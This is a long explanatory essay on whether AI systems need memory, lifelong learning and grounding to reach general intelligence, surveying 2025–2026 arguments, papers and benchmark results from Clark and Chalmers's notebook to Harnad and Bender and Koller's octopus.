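In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers discuss a similar case. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and goes. Another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. Their argument requires that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it says. They are less sure whether he must also have accepted the information at some earlier time.

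Testing Otto without his notebook would correctly show that his brain had lost something, but it would lead to the wrong prediction that he could not reach the museum. Letting him use the notebook would lead to the right one. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore ask the better question for finding out which inventions are missing, while Burnell and colleagues ask the better question for finding out what a machine can do.

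Clark and Chalmers's tentative last condition also helps decide whether internet search counts as memory. Otto's notebook contains what he once knew, unlike an encyclopedia, which contains what other people know. By that rule, notes that a system made from its own conversations would count as its memory, but web pages would not. The notes would also have to be as dependable as Otto's. Those of the open-weight models in *DyadMem* omitted 85% of what mattered, so they fail the requirement that information be available when needed.

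### The patient who could not form new memories

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy. Afterward, Molaison could hold a number in mind by repeating it but lost it once something distracted him, and he formed almost no new memories of facts or events for the rest of his life. His reasoning survived, and Scoville and Milner reported an IQ of 112, slightly higher than before the operation, in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957).

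Molaison is good evidence that a mind can be intelligent at a given moment without storing anything new. It would be odd to deny that he had general intelligence during a conversation, and by the same standard GPT-5's zero for storage did not make its reasoning fake. However, he had 27 years of ordinary memories and an intact working memory, and without either he could hardly have understood the questions on an IQ test.

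He later had a job at a rehabilitation centre, mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays, but after six months he could not describe what he did there. Someone else had to organise the work and get him to it, much as a scaffold does for a language model.

The comparison does not hold for learning skills. Over three days, Molaison got steadily better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, even though he did not remember practicing. A language model with good notes can look up much of what happened in yesterday's session, but the practice itself has not made it more skilled, and notes do little to make up for that.

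### How much a better memory should change a forecast

If AGI must match a person on every kind of mental task, it needs memory, since nearly everyone can recall a story from two days ago. But engineers can substitute for some kinds of memory much more easily than others. Stored files already keep facts and past decisions fairly well, and memory scores are rising without any new theory of how a model should remember. Such progress would probably happen whether AGI was near or far.

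Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a system recalling 95% of the facts from a year of conversations by 2028 is 0.95 if AGI is near and 0.85 if it is far. Success would raise a 30% estimate that AGI is near only to 32%. Failure would lower it to about 13%, because failing to solve such an ordinary problem after so much effort would be surprising.

Memory is harder to measure than the number of tests suggests. *Agent Zero Memory* and *DyadMem*, published within about two months of each other, reported headline scores of 96% and 57%, and neither is wrong. A forecaster would learn more from a test that uses a history too long for any context window, includes facts that change, lets the system choose what to save, and grades its actions. Hendrycks and colleagues include a requirement that would make such a test even harder, which is that the system must apply a user's corrections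 consistently and without a reminder. For example, an AI video editor that can list every complaint the boss has made since January passes a memory test, but the boss will care more about whether the next cut has the same faults.

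## Lifelong learning

Lifelong learning means that a system keeps learning from its work for as long as it is in use, as when an AI video editor stops repeating its old faults. This takes more than storing information. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines the goal as increasing competence as the world changes, which includes unlearning. If the audience's tastes shift, the editor has to drop habits that used to be right.

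*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents at professional work, writes the process as

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the scaffold has saved, e is new experience, and U is the procedure that turns experience into changes. In today's products, θ stays fixed and only s changes. Much of the disagreement about lifelong learning is over how much a system can learn through changes to s alone.

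### Forgetting, plasticity and transfer

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks. For example, a tiny network might multiply two inputs by two weights and add the results. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2, so weights of 1 and 1 solve it. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 0. Training on B lowers the first weight to 0 but doesn't change the second, which has no effect on the answer. The network can now do B, but its answer to A has dropped from 2 to 1. Weights of 0 and 2 would have solved both tasks, and training that alternated between A and B would have found them.

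Developers mix old examples into new training so that the network keeps its earlier abilities. Some theories of the brain describe a similar process, in which the hippocampus stores an experience quickly and the cortex absorbs it slowly, mixed with other memories. Mixing in old examples gets less practical as the number of tasks grows, since someone has to keep examples of everything the network should still be able to do.

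Loss of plasticity is the opposite problem, in which earlier training makes later learning harder. For example, some of a network's units may start to output zero for every input, after which training can no longer change them. Such a network may learn new tasks poorly even if it remembers its old ones well.

Positive transfer means each skill speeds up the next. Researchers measure transfer by testing a model on every task after each stage of training. Suppose a model scores 40% on spreadsheets at the start and 50% after training only on invoices. Its forward transfer is 10 points. If its score on invoices then falls from 80% to 65% while it trains on spreadsheets, its backward transfer is −15 points, which indicates forgetting.

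The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that scale has eased forgetting and loss of plasticity, and that weak transfer is the real gap between models and people. Developers train language models in stages on very different material, from web text to reinforcement learning, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Wider networks forget less on image tasks, partly because the updates for different tasks interfere less. Pretrained networks forget less than networks trained from scratch, and the advantage grows with size. Some forgetting is also shallow, in that the early layers often still contain the information for an old task and retraining the last layers restores the skill.

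Lampinen's evidence shows that forgetting is manageable when engineers plan each stage and check the result, but a model that learned on the job wouldn't have engineers to do this. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), researchers trained existing models further on newer text. Across models and settings, the versions that gained more knowledge also lost more, in nearly equal amounts, although some gained more than they lost. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* also mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. So forgetting is a smaller problem than it was in the tiny networks of the 1980s, but the problem would probably come back in a system that updated itself every day.

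Lampinen seems right that transfer is limited in language models. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better afterward. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, yet they don't learn an entirely new field as efficiently as that training would suggest, and there is no general recipe for carrying what they pick up in one context window into later work. Lampinen adds that a model may not need lifelong learning to reach any particular goal, such as a new mathematical result. Transfer is the most informative of these measures for a forecaster, because a system can avoid forgetting by not learning anything.

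### Patel's argument and the replies

Lifelong learning became a central issue in AGI forecasts partly because of Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Its premise is that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements, and that raw intelligence matters less. Patel's human editors became very good by noticing what the audience liked, without anyone building them a practice environment for each part of the job. Patel rated the models of the time 5 out of 10 at tidying transcripts and choosing clips. That would be a promising start for a new employee, but the models did not improve from there.

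Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the essay, doubted that this premise applies to most work. In mid-2025, models could not match three hours of a human programmer's work, and Greenblatt thought this was usually because they got confused or planned poorly. A worker with those faults would fail on the first day, before there was anything to learn on the job. But this objection gets weaker as models improve at short tasks, because a larger share of the remaining failures will be failures to learn.

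Patel's next premise is that models do not improve this way. A user can keep rewriting the instructions, but can't give a model general feedback and expect it to get better over the following months. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning does change the model, but Patel considers it much less deliberate and adaptive than human learning. Greenblatt disagrees, arguing that people learning on the job probably notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is a lot like reinforcement learning. On this view, models learn less well because they are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, both of which are differences of degree. Greenblatt also thought fine-tuning would probably solve Patel's transcript problem, and that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use product.

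The last premise is that longer contexts will not fix this. Patel imagines a saxophone teacher who lets each student make one attempt, sends them away at the first mistake, and writes detailed instructions for the next student, who tries to play Charlie Parker without having practised. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. Patel thinks text summaries of experience are similarly brittle, except in programming, where most of what matters is already text.

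Patel's analogy is persuasive about physical skills and tacit judgement, but it makes the model's position look worse than it is. The students in it are all beginners, whereas a language model starts each session with a great deal of skill. The model is more like a series of professional saxophonists who each join the same band for one night. Notes on the band's repertoire and favourite tempos would help them a lot, but they would still not play as well with the band as someone who had been in it for a year.

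Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied in the newsletter Interconnects that Patel had described "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Models are very good at inferring what someone wants from context, but hardly anyone has put all the relevant context of their job into a form that a model can read. Lambert's entire newsletter came to an estimated 500,000 tokens, which would have fitted into an existing model's context window, but Lambert had never tried giving it to one. Lambert expects better retrieval, longer context windows and stronger reasoning to produce systems whose behaviour is indistinguishable from lifelong learning, even if they do not learn the way people do.

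Lambert's reply works best for jobs that leave good records. A model with every draft, comment and audience figure in its context window might infer much of an editor's taste, even if nobody had described it in writing. But the model would have to infer that taste again in each session, and it could learn little from decisions that left no record.

The participants' forecasts differed more than their descriptions of the problem. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person, but has since forecast earlier dates. An author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, gave the same odds for the end of 2028, expecting AI programmers to speed up the necessary research. Lambert expected better management of context in 2026 and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027. Anthropic's staff were the most optimistic. According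 to Transformer, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem "is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

### Can a frozen model learn by writing things down?

Steven Byrnes thinks Lambert's approach cannot produce "real" continual learning, however long the context window gets. He has in mind programs like AlphaZero, which began with random weights and reached expert level at board games by playing against itself. Its weights changed throughout, and it had no expert games to copy.

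Byrnes imagines a developer who trains a transformer to predict the moves of a program as that program learns to play Atari from scratch over a million steps. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. If left running, the original program might discover strategies it had never used. Byrnes expects that the transformer would not, because it would have to work out, using fixed weights, how millions of weight changes would have altered a different network, and in practice the only way to find that out is to make the changes.

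Pretraining teaches language models to predict what people write. Byrnes argues that a model can imitate someone who knows a subject, or even someone who has spent a month on an introductory course, but not the process by which that person would go on to build a new field over many years.

Byrnes often illustrates this with linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices (grids of numbers) and the transformations they describe. Suppose a developer removes all linear algebra from a model's training data, then puts a textbook on the subject in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the book doesn't cover, or develop the ideas further. Nearly every sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar concept to another. A transformer computes each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, each of which builds on the one below. To understand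 eigenvectors, it must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. If this takes more steps than the model has layers, it runs out of layers before it understands eigenvectors, and it starts the next token at the first layer with the same weights.

One reply is that a model can build on what it has understood by writing it down. After working out what a matrix does, for example, it can write a simple explanation. Its lowest layers take that explanation as input when computing later tokens, so the model can start from a conclusion that previously took all its layers to reach. The number of layers then no longer limits the number of steps in its reasoning. Developers could also use reinforcement learning to reward explanations that later help the model.

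Byrnes answers that the model's notes are just more text, in effect a longer textbook. Textbooks already explain that a matrix can represent a transformation. If no textbook could get a model that hasn't learned linear algebra to understand eigenvectors in a single pass through its layers, its own notes couldn't either. A human student gains from her notes because weeks of study change her brain, and sentences that once meant nothing to her begin to make sense. If she could send the notes back to herself at the start of the course, she would still need weeks to learn the subject.

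The main question is whether a good enough explanation exists. Byrnes assumes that it does not, and nobody has run the experiment. In some cases a written result clearly shortens the work. A model that knows arithmetic could follow the rule for multiplying matrices, try several examples, and write down that a certain matrix doubles the length of every vector. It could then use that fact later without deriving it again. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is some evidence that written results can support much longer work, since a proof that long must contain many new results that depend on one another. This evidence is not conclusive, because Lean lets a prover use a result without understanding why it is true, and Alpöge was learning in the ordinary human way throughout.

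Even if Byrnes is right, the argument applies only to models with frozen weights. Byrnes does not claim that language models can't become superintelligent, and leaves open whether a program that kept collecting data and retraining a model could learn continually. If it could, the learning would come from the retraining, not from imitation.

### Notes, distillation and generated weights

*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) classifies methods by when a system learns, what drives the change, and where the new ability accumulates. The last is most relevant to the dispute between Lambert and Byrnes.

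The simplest place for an agent to store what it learns is a text file, where it writes down what worked for use in similar tasks. Some agents also save procedures as "skills", which may include working code. With a method called ACE, the model adds and deletes entries in a playbook after each task. Another method, GEPA, rewrites the model's instructions, tests the new versions and keeps the best. People can read and correct such files, but the model has to read them each time it uses them.

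Context distillation moves information from the context window into the weights. Suppose a note says that a firm's financial year starts in July. Asked when the year starts, the model gives "July" a probability of 98% with the note in its window and 5% without it. Training then adjusts the model's weights until its predictions without the note match the original model's predictions with it, so it can answer "July" without the note. This can work for skills as well as facts, but it takes a training run, and nobody can distil every conversation into one model.

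Such training is cheaper when it changes only a small number of weights. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the developer freezes a large grid of weights, trains two thin grids, and adds their product to the original. A 4,096-by-4,096 grid contains about 16.8 million weights, while two 4,096-by-8 grids contain 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. Removing the thin grids restores the original model exactly. Transformer compares LoRA to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, which works well for changing a recipe but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

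Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026, avoids a separate training run for each document. A second network generates the small grids directly from the document, in effect estimating what thousands of training steps would have produced. This makes weight updates almost immediate. Byrnes does not think it counts as real continual learning. The second network's estimates are presumably good only when the new material resembles its training data, so it may fail on a truly new field, where Byrnes expects frozen models to fail too.

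Other researchers have changed the model's design. Google's Titans adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Google's Nested Learning uses layers that change at different speeds, so the fast ones can absorb new information while the slow ones preserve old skills. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". The model Google built with it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google did not test whether the model could learn new skills in realistic settings.

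Changing a model's weights can produce behaviour that changing its scaffold did not. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that modifies both. When its task was to clean up noisy biological data, the first version with new weights began rounding its estimates to whole numbers and replacing negative ones with zero, which makes sense for counts. None of the earlier scaffold changes had included this step. But the rule would fit in one line of a text file, so notes could have contained it too.

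### What the tests of 2026 found

A system that does well on a long series of tasks may have learned from them or may have been good at them from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every problem. Their measure is

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

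If a system scores 20% without experience and 40% with it, and the maximum is 100%, its gain is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%.

In one of the six tasks, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It earns more by using fewer exploratory queries, so remembering how the database works helps. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, which makes part of what the system knew wrong. Models often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

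Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average gain across the six tasks, 25.4%, with its whole history in the context window. It gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. Opus 4.7, a larger Claude model, gained 19.5% with its full history, so the more capable model did not learn faster. GPT-5.4 with ACE's playbook gained only 8.6% and cost $62.80 per run, about twice as much as Sonnet with its full history. The systems learned most about predicting sales and mapping radio transmitters, but even the best one learned almost nothing from experience at poker or epidemiology.

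With GPT-5.4, the memory tool Mem0 gained 20.2% and plain context gained 20.1%, with margins of error of at least six points, so Asawa and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. *EvoMemBench* (2026), a broader comparison of 15 memory methods, found that long contexts remained highly competitive and that memory helped most when the context was insufficient or the task difficult. Both results favour Lambert's recipe of more context over elaborate note-taking, but also suggest that it achieves only about a quarter of the available improvement. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes the weights.

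An agent's saved notes can make it perform worse. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent repaired code and saved what it learned, but advice from one kind of repair interfered with others. When the agent retrieved only advice from the same kind of repair, its average score was 0.063 higher than when it used all its notes for every repair, and 0.055 higher than when it never updated its notes. Using all the notes was therefore slightly worse than never updating them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a more extreme case in which a model repeatedly condensed its notes. The notes helped at first, but after enough rounds the model did worse than it would have with no memory.

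*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared learning through notes with learning through weight changes, testing eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small model with about 8 billion weights. In one experiment, the model learned to use tools, then answer finance questions, then answer biology questions. GEPA improved the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT, a form of distillation that keeps the model close to its previous version, was the only method that ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

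Different methods did best in the other experiments. One used Wikipedia facts, some that changed from month to month and some that stayed the same, and scored answers from 0 to 1. Another asked the model to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. The untrained model was right about half the time.

| Method | What it changes | Wikipedia facts | Share prices |
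|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Instructions | Learned the most new facts, but fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on unchanged ones | Got worse on later years |
| SDFT | All the weights | Fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on unchanged facts | Rose to about 62% on later years |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | All the weights | Gained 1.6 points on average without losing unchanged facts | Got worse on earlier and later years |
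| Cartridges | A small added component | Hardly changed | Stayed at about 55–58% |

SDFT keeps a model close to its earlier version, which helped when the underlying pattern was stable and hurt when a fact had changed. GRPO had the opposite results, probably because share prices are so noisy that it often rewarded wrong reasoning. If the same holds for larger models, a general lifelong learner will need several ways of learning and a way to choose between them. It may not hold, since Lampinen's argument implies that an 8-billion-parameter model forgets more than a large one would.

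Storing a new fact also doesn't guarantee that a system can use it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which draws on news, changes to programming tools and users' changing preferences. The benchmark tests six abilities, including replacing an outdated belief, combining a new fact with older knowledge, and bringing up a relevant fact without being asked. Methods that retrieve information and methods that train on it both showed systematic failures. Weight updates alone therefore don't guarantee the understanding that Byrnes thinks frozen models lack.

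*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, most closely resembles a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 ladders, each a series of five assignments for a single role in a field such as finance or healthcare. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and later assignments draw on tools, files and preferences from earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed 23.3% of the ladders, even with a chance to revise failed work after feedback. Across 17 systems, the chance to revise added a median of 5.3 percentage points.

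These low scores do not show how much the agents learned. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass 46% of all assignments and complete 24% of the ladders, almost matching Claude Code. But if later assignments are harder, an agent would have to learn something to keep passing 75% of those it reached. Running the same agent without its saved notes, as Asawa and colleagues did, would show how much it learned.

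### How the 2025 predictions turned out

With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction looks wrong on the public evidence. *Continual Learning Exam* describes agents such as Claude Cowork and Codex as following set procedures for saving memories and skills, with some freedom to choose what to keep. It places them on the lowest of five tiers of lifelong learning, with early signs of the second. An agent on the third tier would adapt its way of learning to suit an unfamiliar field, without new procedures from its designers. Liu sets a similar standard for human-level learning but also requires the system to collect its own training data from new experience.

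Amodei's remark was too vague to be clearly right or wrong. Lambert's forecast for 2026 has done better, since ChatGPT's memory and Codex's notes both improved a good deal. Patel expected a broken early version of lifelong learning well before a working one, and current agents fit that description fairly well.

Newer models might soon make these results outdated. The systems in *Continual Learning Exam* used models such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and ARC-AGI-3 scores rose abruptly between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. A similar jump on the exam would not be very surprising, although its assignments are much more varied than ARC-AGI-3's games.

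Companies also have reasons to keep a model's weights frozen even if it could keep learning. Separate weights for every user are expensive to update and run. Users could deliberately teach a model to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi also warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid if a model keeps changing. The absence of lifelong learning from products is therefore weaker evidence about the state of research than it seems, since a company could have a working method and use it only internally.

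If a good method does arrive, it could have a much larger effect than one employee getting better at one job. Patel points out that copies of a model could pool what they learn in thousands of workplaces, so a single system would in effect learn every job at once. Greenblatt adds that this might happen slowly if efficient learning took a lot of computation.

### Sutton and Javed's alternative

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks the field made a mistake when it separated training from use. He left John Carmack's AI company Keen in July 2026 to start Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In October, Sutton and the lab's co-founder, Khurram Javed, explained their position in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton objects even to the term "continual learning", because all learning is continual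 and animals have no separate training phase. Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

Their main argument, which they call the big world hypothesis, is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent knows is an approximation that it has to keep correcting. For the same reason, they consider training on synthetic data "a big mistake". They want to build a system with a trillion weights that learns continuously from its own experience and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power consumption of a human brain.

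The hypothesis is a good reason to doubt that developers can train a model in advance for every job, since no dataset will include what a particular boss thinks of a particular cut. It does not show that the weights have to change, because an agent can also correct an approximation by editing a file. Sutton's claim that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" also needs more support. It relies on the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used units. Sutton and colleagues developed it to prevent loss of plasticity, the ability to keep learning, but a network that keeps this ability may still overwrite what it knew.

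Oak Lab's approach and Lambert's imply different test results. If Lambert is right, gains like those Asawa and colleagues measured should keep rising as frozen models get longer context windows and reason better. If Sutton and Byrnes are right, the gains should level off as the work gets longer and moves further from the training data, until someone builds a system that safely changes its own weights. Forty questions about a database are too few to tell who is right. A better test would be to give an agent six months of work in one unfamiliar job, then check whether it learned the sixth month's tasks faster than the first month's.

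## Grounding in perception and the physical world

Sutton and Javed want a machine to learn from its own experience of the world. Many critics of language models think the lack of such experience is a more basic problem than the lack of lifelong learning. They argue that a system that has only read about coffee mugs does not know what a mug is, because nothing connects its words to the things they are about. Philosophers and AI researchers call this connection grounding, but they use the word for at least three different things, only some of which bear on how near AGI is.

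### Three meanings of grounding

Grounding sometimes means reference, the relation by which the word "mug" picks out mugs. Reference can be very indirect. Most people can refer to quarks, though they know about them only from books.

Grounding can also mean a tie between a concept and perception or action. For most people, the concept of a mug is tied to how a mug looks, how its handle feels and the movement of lifting it. Someone blind from birth can refer to the colour red but lacks the usual tie between the word and the experience of seeing the colour.

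In robotics, the concern is often practical competence, such as picking up a full mug without spilling it. Wozniak's coffee test measures this.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes five senses of grounding: reference, connection to perception and action, links between words, shared understanding between speakers, and links to a database.

Having a body is also different from perceiving. A program that counts people in security footage perceives them but has no body to act with. A body also doesn't automatically ground a model's words. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a robot whose language model only translates requests into commands for a separate controller. They argue that such a model doesn't gain the ability to refer to new things just because another part of the system moves.

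### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad, who gave the problem its name, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more characters, so the learner would never find out what any of them meant. Harnad thinks adding the whole of Chinese literature would not help.

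The argument starts from the premise that a symbolic program manipulates symbols according to rules based on their shapes. People can interpret the symbols, but the interpretation is in their own heads. But human thoughts mean something without anyone else interpreting them. Harnad concludes that thinking cannot consist only of manipulating symbols.

Harnad's proposed solution was to ground a basic vocabulary in the senses. A system would learn which visual features distinguish horses from other things and attach the word "horse" to those features. If it had learned "stripes" in the same way, it could be told that a zebra is a horse with stripes and then recognise the first one it saw. It could therefore learn most words from descriptions, without perceiving the things they refer to.

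Models that learn from captioned pictures come fairly close to this design. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn the link between images and names. But in *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad still says that ChatGPT doesn't understand anything, because it lacks direct sensorimotor grounding. Harnad also contrasts the ordinary Turing test with one that requires a machine to match people's ability to sense and act in the physical world as well as their verbal ability. No current robot could pass the second test. Harnad does admit to being surprised by how much ChatGPT can do.

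In a footnote to the 1990 paper, Harnad called grounding a problem "only for cognitive modeling, not for AI in general". If symbols alone produced all the performance engineers wanted, engineers would have no reason to require that the symbols mean anything to the machine. The paper never implied that ungrounded machines would be bad at intellectual work, though Harnad did expect grounding to improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

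### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, connected the same worry to performance. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the two. The octopus manages small talk and gets by with empty praise when the other castaway describes a coconut catapult, but it can't help when she asks how to fight off a bear with sticks.

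Bender and Koller argue that meaning is a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which lies outside language. Because text contains only the words, a learner with only text lacks the information needed to learn that relation, however much text it has. They add that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up the deception.

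That last step is the weakest, because a learner can also pick up general rules from text, and people have written a great deal about how ropes bend and what weight they hold. When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" But their practical prediction fared badly within about three years. By 2023, as Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out, language models often gave plausible answers to the catapult question.

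These answers do not show that the models meant anything by them. Bender and Koller's claim about meaning could still be true of a system trained only on text, but they did not extend it to systems that get other information. One of their examples is a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub but has never seen what any program does when it runs. They say it would be unfair to ask this model to run one. Today's programming agents run their code and read the output, and reinforcement learning rewards them when the code passes the tests. Bender and Koller's test for pictures was to ask how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. The best models, trained to connect words with images, can now usually answer such questions.

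### Can a text model refer to the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière reject the premise that training on text alone prevents a model's internal states from referring to things in the world. On their account, which draws on mainstream theories of mental representation, an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it for carrying that information. The second condition makes error possible, because a state can be wrong about a fire only if it has the function of tracking fires, which smoke lacks.

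Text meets the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote it lived among the things they described. For the second, developers fine-tune chatbots to give accurate answers. Accuracy depends on how the world is, so this training favours internal states that carry information about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough, as when a model that predicts moves in a board game comes to track the positions of the pieces.

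In one experiment, researchers showed GPT-3 some colour names with their numerical codes, then asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3 did well, although it had never seen a colour. Web pages are full of such codes, so it may have partly remembered them. A related experiment used small maps made of text characters. GPT-3 could apply words for directions even after the researchers rotated the maps, which is harder to explain by recall.

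Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model needs neither senses nor a body for its words to refer to things, and that having both would not guarantee that they do. They imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model trained to predict the recordings. Its words would have rich ties to perception, but like a text model it would learn only from data that people had produced. They accept that the recordings would contain much more information about the world than text does, and that this model might well speak better, but they see the difference between the two models as one of degree.

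Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects the claim that chatbots have the right kind of history to be grounded in the world. Evolution selected the frog's fly detector through contact with actual flies, because frogs that snapped at shadows went hungry. A chatbot's training depends on what human raters approve of, and Cojocariu argues that this connects the chatbot to the world only through the raters. The objection has some force against training on ratings, but less against training that rewards a model when a program works or a robot gets a mug to the table.

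Cojocariu also concludes that no language-based test can distinguish real grounding from great skill with language. If so, grounding in this sense is useless as an indicator, because forecasters could never tell when a model had acquired it.

Grounding would not be a much more useful indicator even if Coelho Mollo and Millière were right that a language model's words can refer to things in the world. Their theory allows a frog's brain to represent flies, and frogs are not close to general intelligence. They also say that a system can have states that refer to the world without having a mind or understanding language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. For a forecaster, it mainly removes the objection that a model's performance can be dismissed because its words are meaningless.

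### A requirement without a demonstration

Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, claim that language models need embodiment, symbol grounding, causal reasoning and memory to reach human-level intelligence. They argue that these features make human intelligence robust and flexible, so machines need them too. They introduce this argument with "It has long been argued" and cite earlier writers.

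This assumes the requirement without showing it. Deep Blue won at chess without the judgement that human players need. Showing that a faculty is necessary requires evidence that systems without it keep failing at some mental tasks however much they improve in other ways. There is some evidence of this kind for memory, since models given only poor notes cannot answer questions about what the notes omit. Causal reasoning is probably necessary almost by definition, because a system that could not predict the effects of its actions would fail at most of what people do.

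The case for embodiment is much weaker. Mumuni and Mumuni equate it with "the ability to have subjective experiences and feel sensations", which is closer to consciousness than to having a body, and there is no accepted test for consciousness in a machine. Their description of AGI also includes sensorimotor control, which makes some physical ability necessary by definition. Defining AGI as matching people at mental tasks would remove that requirement.

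Their survey even gives a reason to doubt that the body matters most. It notes that human senses and movements are not generally better than those of other higher animals, and attributes the human advantage in thinking largely to language. People might still need bodies to acquire language. But chimpanzees have bodies and good eyesight too, so these cannot explain why people can do mathematics and chimpanzees can't.

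*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) also makes grounding a requirement. It holds that a system does not represent the meanings of its symbols if its representations are connected only to one another, by statistical associations. Even if this is true, a further premise is needed to show that such a system would lack some ability. Bender and Koller supplied one when they argued that the octopus in their thought experiment would eventually be exposed by questions it could not answer, but so far models have kept answering questions that the octopus was supposed to fail.

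### An invented object and a row of mugs

Some researchers have tried to test grounding with words alone. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) told language models about an unknown object called a kluben, which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. The models had to invent a story around it, say what inner traits it would have if it had emotions, and explain how its warmth related to its absorption of light. Oka tested 13 model versions five times each and scored the answers on six criteria worth ten points each. Several proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, consistently scored highly. Scores varied more among the open models, which had at most about 4 billion weights.

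Oka suggests that some models may be acquiring the capacities needed to respond to the grounding problem. The results show that the models can reason consistently about a description, but not that they can ground the word "kluben", which has nothing to refer to because klubens don't exist. A third of the points are also for creativity and style. Harnad's zebra example suggests a better test, in which the examiner could describe an unfamiliar object and ask the system to pick it out from a table of similar ones.

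Oka's other task concerned the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts matter in a changing situation. The model played a city guide and had to choose a route to the library using ten facts, including that a building was about to collapse and that mimosas were in flower. It then had to revise the route because of roadworks. This task is closer to something an employer would care about, although it still involves only words.

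Perception is easier to test because the answers are right or wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, asking each question six times and allowing no tools. About 58% of the questions came with a picture. One of these asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. The questions come in sets of four similar ones, and the table shows how often a model would answer every question in a set correctly four times out of four, which takes 16 correct answers.

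| Model | Mathematics and rules | Reasoning and language | Spatial questions | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 88.9% | 84.0% | 73.9% |
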